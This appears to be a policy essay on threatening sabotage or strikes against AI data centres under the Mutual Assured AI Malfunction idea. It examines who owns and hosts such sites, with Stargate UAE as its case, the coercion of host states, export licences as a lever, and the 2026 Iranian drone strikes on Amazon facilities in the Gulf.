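# Threatening force against AI computing that is privately owned or hosted in third countries

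## The threat to strike AI data centres, and who owns and hosts them

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips, on which companies develop AI models and run them for customers. Some strategists have proposed that states restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage these sites and, as a last resort, to bomb them. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) modelled on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The paper describes one state threatening another state's project, but companies own most of the computing hardware, and some very large new sites are going up in countries that are not themselves competing to build the most powerful AI.

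At Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, the owner and the user of the chips are expected to be different companies. According to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of large sites, the chips will probably belong to G42, a state-backed Emirati company, and OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, will use them. The United Arab Emirates is the host state, the state on whose territory the site stands. It is also the owner's home state, since G42 has its seat there, while the user's home state is the United States. OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains the AI model, and a developer may own none of the machines it trains on.

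### Training a model and serving it

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The developer passes an enormous amount of text and other data through the chips, and after each portion the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to slightly improve its predictions. A frontier run is meant to produce a model more capable than any before it, and it can occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for months. Serving, or inference, comes afterwards, when the finished model answers people's requests without changes to its weights.

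Training and serving AI models make different demands on a data centre. During a training run, all the chips work on one model and have to pool their results after every step, which favours putting them in a single place with very fast connections. Serving involves millions of separate requests, which an operator can spread over many smaller sites, preferably near the users waiting for answers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training is far less tied to any particular country. A government that offers cheap energy, quick permits and capital can therefore compete to host a frontier model's training as well as its serving.

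The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose analysts work from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. They put the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years. That is quick for construction, but long enough that losing a site would hurt its developer. A state can plausibly threaten these sites because they are large, expensive, easy to see from orbit and impossible to move.

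The work inside a data centre is much harder to see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between serving models to users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Operators can also split one site among several customers and jobs. Describing a site as "the data centre that trains the model" is therefore often a simplification.

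### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their March 2025 paper starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, with new weapons able to neutralize even a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state that built it and then lost control of it would endanger everybody. They reason that a rival would lose in either case, and so will not wait to see which happens. The step they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and might, in their example, make a decade of progress in a year.

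Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat deters because attacking a data centre is so much easier than protecting one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to disable any bid it makes for dominance, and will hold back. They think this already describes the situation between the AI powers, and they deny that they are calling for attacks.

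"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible actions as a ladder. The lowest step is espionage, in which a state secretly gathers information about a rival's project. The next is covert sabotage, which leaves a model weaker than its developer expected without revealing that anyone interfered. Overt cyberattacks come third and visibly interrupt the work. The fourth step is kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The highest is broader hostilities, in which a state may threaten things unrelated to AI.

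Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary", and they want states to improve their means of cyberattack partly to avoid escalating that far. They still keep physical strikes on the escalation ladder. Their advice to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would spare the population, makes little sense unless physical destruction remains possible. They also ask for inspections that would let rivals recognise data centres that only serve consumers and leave them alone. Under their scheme, whether a data centre trains models or only serves them therefore determines whether a state should threaten it.

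Strategists describe such threats with older terms. Deterrence means using a threat to prevent someone from doing something, and compellence means using one to make someone start doing something or stop something already under way. Deterrence can work by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gain. A threat's credibility is how strongly the threatened party believes the threatener would act.

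MAIM combines several kinds of coercion. A warning issued before a developer begins a dangerous run is deterrence. The same warning issued during the run is compellence, and it asks the other side to publicly give up something it has already paid for. Mutual assured destruction rests on punishment, since a retaliatory nuclear strike does not undo the first one. Maiming works mainly by denial, because it destroys what the rival wanted. An attacker seeking to punish can strike any asset the rival values, but one seeking to deny has to find the site or sites where the run is taking place, whoever owns them and wherever they are.

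In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would be credible. An attack on American AI infrastructure could bring retaliation, and the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who expected that response might prefer to live with the risk of American dominance. They also could not be sure an attack would work, since a developer might rebuild or move its training to a facility that survived. Wildeford and Delaney also see no clear red line. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, American progress towards superintelligence could come in small steps, none of which obviously warrants an attack. A state could also deter sabotage by hardening and dispersing its computing until an attack looks futile.

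### Governments as stand-ins for companies

The whole debate treats governments as the actors. In the deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, rival states do both the racing and the sabotage, and companies appear chiefly as organisations that an intelligence service could spy on. Two passages elsewhere in the paper come closest to the question of owners and hosts. The introduction mentions that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way, funded by the world's most powerful corporations. The discussion of export controls gives a smuggling example, in which a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. The paper never considers a data centre that is lawfully located in a third country and that another state wants to threaten.

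Their domestic recommendations make the gap wider than it looks. They prefer light-touch legislation to either leaving AI companies alone or nationalising them, so the projects that rivals would threaten would remain in private hands.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's 2025 review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates MAIM as three claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States developed ASI alone. The second is that China would attack American AI development, by cyber means or worse, to prevent this. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, assuming the earlier claims hold. Together, these imply about a one in four chance that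 the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more.

He treats both countries as unified actors. He thinks this is somewhat accurate for China, but notes that in the United States many independent private companies make key decisions about AI development. He keeps the simplification because he expects the US government to take a more active role once China begins to attack.

That defence covers the period after the first attack. Deterrence has to work earlier, while the companies are still deciding for themselves what to train and when, and Delaney's third claim holds only if a government can make them stop. His reasoning also concerns American developers under American jurisdiction. It does not cover machines that are in Abu Dhabi and belong to someone else, a case we have to take seriously given the figures on ownership and location.

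### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, presents a data set of AI supercomputers around the world in which private owners held about 85% of the total in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Both counts miss some machines, and Epoch's figure depends on company disclosures and analysts' guesses about who bought which chips, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

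AI developers often do not own the computing they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, was for a time the exception because it owned most of its machines, but its parent SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some computing that analysts credit to a technology company belongs partly to the firm that developed the building or to outside investors, often through a joint venture. Epoch groups Chinese chips under a single heading but warns against reading this as government ownership, since most of them belong to companies.

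A large AI site does not necessarily serve a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, although their share is growing. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and no single site had reached that size even a year later, so a developer that large must use several sites. A strike on one would interrupt part of the developer's work, along with the work of any other customer there.

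### Where the machines stand

Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. China's share had appeared to reach 40% at the start of 2022, though they suspect that limited data may explain some of that rise. They also caution that a supercomputer's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it, because customers can reach many of these machines over the internet and some belong to companies headquartered in another country.

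The largest individual sites also appear to be American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the three largest sites running in November 2026 were the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. The five largest sites that companies plan to finish by 2028 are all American too, and range from 1,531 to 2,263 megawatts. Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Its database covers an estimated 44% of global AI computing and could be missing a large site. Chinese sites appear to be much smaller. The Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

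On these numbers, a threat against American AI would in most cases be a threat against American territory. That could change in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) described the Emirati plan as a campus of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, nearly five times the capacity of the largest site now running. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI, G42 and American and Japanese partners. The companies promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the work was on schedule and that G42 was in advanced talks with more American firms. In November 2026 Epoch still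 listed the site as under construction and projected that it would reach the full gigawatt in early 2028.

Chips may arrive more slowly than the announcements implied. Under the May 2025 deal, the Emirates were expected to receive 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025), *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch interprets later reports on export agreements to mean that G42, Oracle or both can acquire about 100,000 a year. The Saudi deals are even less definite. Egan describes more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment through separate agreements between companies.

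Egan supports these partnerships but wants frontier AI training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the American lead. If Washington followed that advice, the sites that matter most to MAIM would stay out of third countries, and Gulf data centres would mostly run models trained elsewhere. The little public information about Stargate UAE is consistent with this. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, a trade report on the launch, describes the project as a national platform for low-latency inference, scientific discovery and AI applications in fields such as energy. Low latency matters much more for inference than for training. The three Amazon facilities that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026 were also cloud sites, which rent computing to many customers. No Gulf site is publicly known to train a frontier model.

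Stargate UAE's capacity would not prevent a developer from training AI models there. Epoch projects that the site will hold the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips, the analysts' usual unit of computing power. Its median estimate for everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million. A developer with that much hardware in one place could switch some of it from serving models to training them without changing the outside of the building. A rival state that relied on satellite pictures would have to guess whether this had happened, and a public description from the launch would not reassure it much.

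Malaysia and Singapore have sizeable data-centre industries, but none of the largest sites on Epoch's chart is in South-East Asia. The region matters because Chinese companies can rent computing there. Most chips that these companies own are probably in China, Epoch notes, and it is unclear from public figures how much of the computing they rent offshore is used for training and how much for serving models. If a Chinese developer trained a frontier model in a Malaysian data centre, American planners would face the same problem that Stargate UAE could one day pose for Chinese planners.

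## Whom a threat against a data centre abroad is addressed to

A government that threatens to bomb a rival government's laboratory on the rival's own soil can address the threat to that rival alone, because the rival owns the building, directs the work, governs the territory and commands the forces that would retaliate. At a commercial data centre abroad, these roles can be split among an owner, a developer, a host state and a guarantor. Sometimes one company owns the buildings and another the chips. A guarantor is a state that has promised, or is expected, to defend the host or the site, and it is often the developer's home state.

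The threatener has to choose an addressee, the government or company whose decision it wants to change. It can choose any of the four parties, or several at once. If it chooses a party with no power over the work, it may destroy a site even though nobody refused its demand.

### Who could stop a training run at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a well-documented example of a site where different parties hold these roles. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that people often confuse it with the larger UAE-US AI Campus, most of which is still only planned. The confusion affects the cost figures. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies the minister's estimate to a five-gigawatt project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report,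 gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which fits much better with Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for that gigawatt.

As far as public evidence shows, no model is training there yet. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the working capacity at zero and expected the first 200 megawatts in December, although its newest satellite image was a year old. In August, a manager at Khazna, G42's data-centre company, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, and that customers would receive capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

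According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the partners' announcement on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco provides the network security. SoftBank is listed as a partner but has no stated task. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes G42's subsidiary Khazna as the landlord, which runs the data centres, and another subsidiary, Core42, as the operator of G42's chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother.

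The contracts are not public, so the speeds in this table are rough estimates based on the published division of work.

| Party | Part in Stargate UAE | Could it stop a training run? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer and joint operator | Yes, by halting its own job | Minutes |
| Oracle | Joint operator | Probably, by shutting down machines it manages | Hours |
| G42, with Khazna and Core42 | Builder, funder of the buildings, likely owner of the chips | Yes, by cutting power, cooling or network access | Hours |
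| Emirati government | Host state | Yes, through G42 or the electricity supply | Hours to days |
| US government | Home state of OpenAI and Oracle, likely guarantor | Yes, by ordering either company to stop | Days to weeks, or longer if a company sued |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | No, but it could hold back later deliveries | Months |
| Cisco | Supplier of network security | Unlikely, though it could withdraw support | Weeks or months |
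| SoftBank | Partner without a published task | No | Not applicable |

OpenAI could act fastest, but it is a poor choice of addressee. A rival that fears American dominance wants every American developer to stop, and OpenAI cannot make Google or Anthropic stop. If it stopped alone, it would fall behind them. Only a government can bind all the developers in its jurisdiction, and how quickly Washington could do so would depend on how much legal authority it had prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes close coordination with the US government over the agreement, so Washington has been involved from the start.

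Lenders and investors have the least control over what the machines do. EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026) mentions that two Abu Dhabi banks, First Abu Dhabi Bank and ADCB, backed a $2.6 billion, ten-year loan facility for Khazna. A lender can refuse to lend more, but it cannot interrupt a computation. Shareholders have little more control. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42 and has a seat on its board. G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala set up MGX in 2024, and Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* reports that MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An attack on the site would therefore hurt Emirati investors in the tenant and American investors in the landlord, who had no say over the run.

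The owner's nationality may also change. According to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors. A Chinese threat against the site would today concern an Emirati owner and an American developer. After the change, both companies would be American, though the site would still be on Emirati soil.

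### What a threat needs in order to work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian research group that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a checklist for successful deterrence to Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal. Under this checklist, the forbidden act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the threatener must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The other side must believe that the threatener can and will act. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side would gain, and its leaders must respond to incentives.

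MIRI applies the checklist to the governments of the United States and China, which threaten each other directly. Between two governments it is reasonable to assume that the threatened party hears the threat and can do what the threatener wants. At a site like Stargate UAE, neither is certain. A threat against such a site needs three further things:

1. The addressee receives the threat and understands that it is the one who has to act.
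2. The addressee is able to comply in time.
3. The addressee trusts that compliance will spare the site.

A public threat can reach everyone, but most of those who hear it may be unable to do what it demands. W.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Iran threatened in a video to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. G42 and OpenAI could learn from the video that their project was in danger, but only Washington could decide whether to bomb the power plants. A private warning may fail to reach someone who could act on it. For example, a message from Beijing to Washington might never reach the company in Abu Dhabi that could switch the machines off.

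To comply with a threat, a host government needs to know what its data centres are being used for, as well as have authority over them. A landlord normally knows who its customers are and how much electricity they use, but it may not know whether they are training a model or serving one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) promises joint work on know-your-customer checks and reserves the campus's computing for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. These checks establish who rents the chips, but to enforce a ban on particular training runs, the Emirati government would also need to inspect what its tenants do with them or rely on what the tenants report.

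Trust is the hardest of the three to obtain, because a threatener that cannot see into the building cannot confirm that a run has stopped and may attack an addressee that has complied. It may also have other reasons to attack. The Straits Times places Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack during the Iran war. In a war between the United States and China, a large American-operated site near an American base would be in danger whatever its chips were computing, and the Emirati government would know this when it weighed a Chinese demand. MIRI's checklist has no item for assuring the addressee that compliance will prevent an attack. MIRI discusses assurances only near the end, where it suggests research into accompanying the threats with credible assurances about sharing the benefits of AI.

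### Coercing a host state

The closest research concerns armed groups. In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili study how states use threats or force against a host state to make it stop a non-state actor on its soil. The book follows Israel's use of this strategy against all its neighbours over seventy years, with shorter comparisons to India and Turkey.

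Pearlman and Atzili find that weak host states, which might seem the easiest for a powerful state to coerce, are the ones that cannot do what it demands. To act against an armed group, a government needs decision-making coherent enough to recognise that stopping the group is in the national interest, officials and police able to stop it, and enough support at home to survive the unpopularity of doing so. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* they call the strategy of coercing the host "bound to fail" when its regime is weak.

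*Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion*, an interview with the online magazine Jadaliyya, uses Egypt as its example. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed from Egyptian-controlled territory to attack Israel, and Israel retaliated against the Egyptian state. Both King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew him wanted to stop the crossings, but neither had enough control over the Gaza Strip to do so. After the Suez War of 1956 Nasser's regime was much stronger, and Israel had shown him that he could not win another war. Egypt then took measures along the border that prevented the attacks. Both the regime's strength and its incentive had changed, so the example does not show that strength alone is enough.

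In 2006 Israel bombed Lebanon to make its government restrain Hezbollah, the Shiite armed movement, but the government lacked the strength to do so and had little reason to trust Israel. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, the Israeli chief of staff reportedly replied that this was not his business. Nabih Berri, the speaker of the Lebanese parliament, reportedly sent Israel a secret promise that his Amal movement would stay neutral if Israel left it alone. Israel attacked Amal anyway, which left Lebanese factions with little reason to think that cooperation would protect them. Pearlman and Atzili attribute Israel's persistence in attacking host states to strategic culture, the shared belief among its leaders that such attacks are the right response whether or not they work.

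*Triadic Coercion* concerns hosts. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) extends the idea to any third party with influence over the target. In its model, a target is resilient if the coercer's own pressure does not move it. A third party has leverage if it controls something the target needs, and the target is vulnerable if it depends on that third party. A coercer that cannot move the target directly puts pressure on the third party until the third party's interests clash with the target's.

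The article compares three cases. Israel failed to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah in the 1990s. Nazi Germany succeeded in 1938 when Britain and France forced Czechoslovakia to yield, and the Soviet Union succeeded in 1973 when the United States put pressure on Israel. In the two successful cases, the third parties were more powerful states that the target relied on for support, and the target was outside their territory. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a threat should be addressed to the party on which the developer depends most, which may not be the state where the data centre stands.

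### How far the comparison with armed groups holds

By Pearlman and Atzili's standard, the United Arab Emirates is a strong host. State-backed bodies plan electricity generation, transmission and much of the demand together, according to The National, and the utilities Taqa and Ewec are building a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically to supply data centres. Few people make the decisions. A foreign government that warned the Emirati national security adviser about a training run at Stargate UAE would be speaking to the man who controls the company that probably owns the chips. The Emirati government could cut power, cancel permits or instruct G42.

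Turning off a data centre is also far easier than disarming a militia, and nobody in Abu Dhabi would have to fight to do it. But the tenant, OpenAI, is from the United States, the Emirates' most important partner. In return for access to advanced American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, The Straits Times reports. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said of this commitment, "We are not hedging" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). If the Emirati government shut out OpenAI because China demanded it, it would endanger its chip supply and perhaps its military protection. It would also be giving way on something it regards as its own. The head of its cyber-security council wants data centres secured "as sovereign assets" (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*,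 2026).

The Emirates would therefore be more likely to refuse to comply than to be unable to. Unlike the Egyptian governments of the early 1950s, which wanted to comply but could not, the Emirati government could comply within days but would have strong reasons not to. Pearlman and Atzili's finding implies one less obstacle to coercing a Gulf state, but it does not show whether that state would fear China's displeasure or America's more.

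Developers also depend less than armed groups on a particular piece of territory. Raiders lose most of their usefulness without a base next to the border they want to cross, but a developer can continue anywhere it has enough chips. Developers save copies of a model during training, and MIRI notes that after sabotage they can restart from the last good one. If the Emirati government cut the power, OpenAI would lose the work since the last saved copy but could resume the run at one of its American sites. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would equal about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. In the terms of the triangular model, OpenAI would have high resilience and low vulnerability to its host. Its dependence would grow if the full gigawatt came online and a run used most of it.

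### China and a developer in the Gulf

If China learned of a dangerous OpenAI run at Stargate UAE and wanted it to end, the obvious government to threaten would be Washington, which has legal authority over OpenAI and could stop the run everywhere at once. The site's location would matter mainly because China could strike it without attacking American territory. Washington would have to make the concession, while the damage would fall first on Emirati buildings and probably Emirati chips. American leaders might accept the loss of the site and move the work, especially if they thought they were close to winning. MIRI similarly argues that governments may let private developers press ahead because they fear that any intervention would spoil their own chance of winning.

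If China addressed its threat to Abu Dhabi instead, it would do better to ask for less. Before the chips were running, it could demand that the site only serve models and never train frontier ones. The host would give up much less by not starting a training run than by stopping one under way. The UAE would keep the local AI services it wants, and the demand would overlap with Egan's advice to Washington about where frontier training should take place. China would still need a way to check compliance, and it would have less to offer or withhold than before because the UAE has already given up its AI ties with Chinese firms.

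A developer that belongs to the host state would be easier to threaten. Cabral mentions two Emirati models, Jais, which G42's subsidiary Core42 developed, and K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Both are well short of the frontier, so the case is hypothetical for now. If a later Emirati model reached the frontier, the owner, the developer and the host would all answer to the same small leadership, which would be the obvious addressee of a threat and could comply within hours. The situation would resemble the rivalry between two governments that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The main complication would be the guarantor, since China would have to consider whether the United States would defend an Emirati project. If the US government itself wanted to stop the project, it would be threatening a partner that hosts its troops, and it would have little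 reason to threaten bombing.

Even a state-owned developer can run some of its computing abroad. SemiAnalysis reports that Core42 also operates chips in American and African data centres, with further sites planned in France and Italy. To resist pressure, the Emirati government could move some work abroad, although moving it to the United States would give Washington more control over it.

### Export licences as a cheaper lever

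The United States designs most of the world's leading AI chips and controls where companies may send them, including later transfers between companies inside a foreign country. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains how these export controls have applied to the Emirates since July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, issued a new rule. Advanced chips for the Emirates still require a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and five other American companies. State-owned corporations do not qualify as government agencies.

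G42 and Core42 received approval for only 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must either become US companies or apply to the bureau, which will consider their compliance record and US security interests. Washington therefore has a deadline for deciding about the probable owner of Stargate UAE's chips. If it wanted G42 to refuse a particular customer or allow inspections, it could make that a condition of approval. The three conditions for a successful threat are much easier to meet this way than with a threat to bomb the data centre, because G42 would receive the demand through an ordinary application, could comply by changing a contract, and would have reason to believe that Washington would keep its side of the bargain, since both want the trade to continue.

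Washington can refuse licences for future chips, but chips already installed would keep running, so the effect of a refusal depends on its timing. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold the equivalent of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about an eighth of the computing planned for the site. If Washington stopped deliveries after that phase, the site would stay at that level. If it waited until 2028, a refusal would only prevent replacements and further expansion.

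The same lever would suit an American government that wanted to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on chips rented in Malaysia. Washington would naturally address the threat to the landlord, which probably wants to buy the next generation of American chips, and could make future deliveries depend on ending the Chinese contract. Where current rules do not require an export licence, Washington can introduce that requirement on its own. The landlord could cut off the customer within hours, and the Malaysian government would not have to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing. China would object, but it would not have to respond to an attack on its company's property. The developer might move the work to chips inside China, where American export rules can restrict new supplies but landlords will not follow Washington's instructions.

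Political ties can make it hard for the United States to withdraw export approval, even where doing so would be effective. The July rule rewarded the Emirates for fighting alongside the United States against Iran. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, not even Israel, has the same status, and that earlier administrations held back for fear that the technology would leak to China. Withdrawing approval would now mean punishing a wartime ally. The terms may also keep changing, since the US Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

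MIRI asks why the world has not yet seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. One reason may be that the United States has been able to use these controls, which are less dangerous. China has no equivalent tool against a site full of American chips. It could restrict minerals that chipmakers need, but that would hit the whole industry and would not stop a particular training run. A Chinese government that felt threatened by a run in Abu Dhabi would therefore have fewer options between diplomatic protest and sabotage.

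### Enforcing a ban in a neutral state

A group of states acting under a treaty could also make the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine in 2023 for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. MIRI quotes him as saying that if a country outside the agreement broke the ban, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That country might be a neutral state where a private company had built a large data centre.

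The threat would naturally be addressed to the host government, and Pearlman and Atzili's finding would apply directly. A capable government could close the site, while a weak one might have no inspectors who understood it and might depend on the company for revenue. A coalition would have an advantage over China or the United States acting alone, because its members would have accepted the same limits themselves. Giving way to China would help China in a race, whereas giving way to a coalition that had really stopped its own development would not give anyone a lead. The host would also have more reason to expect that the coalition's demand was about AI and would end once the site closed. The coalition would lose this advantage if its members kept exceptions for themselves.

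MIRI doubts that the threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* could enforce a limit. Hendrycks has given fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, but MIRI answers that this leaves almost no time to react. Capabilities are hard to predict, and developers can improve a model after training it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use threats to secure inspections, which MIRI calls circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI sees only one way around this, which is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. It regards such threats as unprecedented, and states would have reason to resist them as blackmail.

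MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. This would also make the host state better able to act on a threat. A government may not know what software a tenant is running, but it knows when someone asks for land and hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and it can refuse the permit before any training run begins. However, the line would also catch sites that only serve finished models, which Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to leave alone. Stargate UAE would cross it even if nobody ever trained a model there. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

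One company with one large cluster would be easier to stop than a national industry. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither sabotage nor strikes ever halted development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. The countries in those exercises had many sites and could replace them. A company in a neutral state probably would not, particularly if the coalition included the countries that make advanced chips and refused to sell it more. If the company had bought its chips before the ban, licensing could no longer control them, and the coalition would depend on the host government to cut the power. Yudkowsky's airstrike would become relevant only if that government refused or was too weak to do so.

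## The 2026 Iranian strikes and threats against data centres in the Gulf

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a training run. The closest events happened in 2026, when Iranian drones hit commercial data centres run by an American company in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Iran did both as a party to a war, and none of its stated reasons concerned training AI models.

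The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded the same day by firing drones and missiles at neighbouring states that host American forces. By mid-March it had launched thousands, and the Emirates had received more than any other Gulf state, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Emirati officials said their defences stopped over 90%. Data centres were a small part of the damage from those that got through, which also hit airports, hotels, apartment blocks and Dubai's financial district. Gulf governments had counted at least 11 civilian deaths by 16 March.

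### Three Amazon sites on 1 March

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Emirati data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The company at first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On 2 March it named drones as the cause in a notice reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Another drone had come down close to a third Amazon building, in Bahrain. Amazon described damage to the structures and power supply, and water damage from putting out the fires, as Chan reported in *Iran's revenge* (2026).

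It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the building in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars news agency claimed on Telegram that the attack was deliberate. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the building or was aimed at something else nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The Fars claim deserves little weight, because a government at war benefits from presenting an accidental hit as planned.

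The Emirati strikes were very probably deliberate. RUSI points out that Iran had been hitting its Gulf targets fairly precisely and that a data centre is large. Two stray drones are also unlikely to have hit two separate Amazon sites on the same morning. Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, groups of buildings far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline for more than a day, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

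Amazon designs its services so that other buildings take over when one fails, but the region could not make up for losing most of two zones at once. The ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay and the software company Snowflake all had outages, according to the digital-rights group SMEX, and some people in the Emirates could not use their banking apps. The effect outside the Gulf was small, which Chan contrasts with earlier AWS failures, in which software faults interrupted services around the world.

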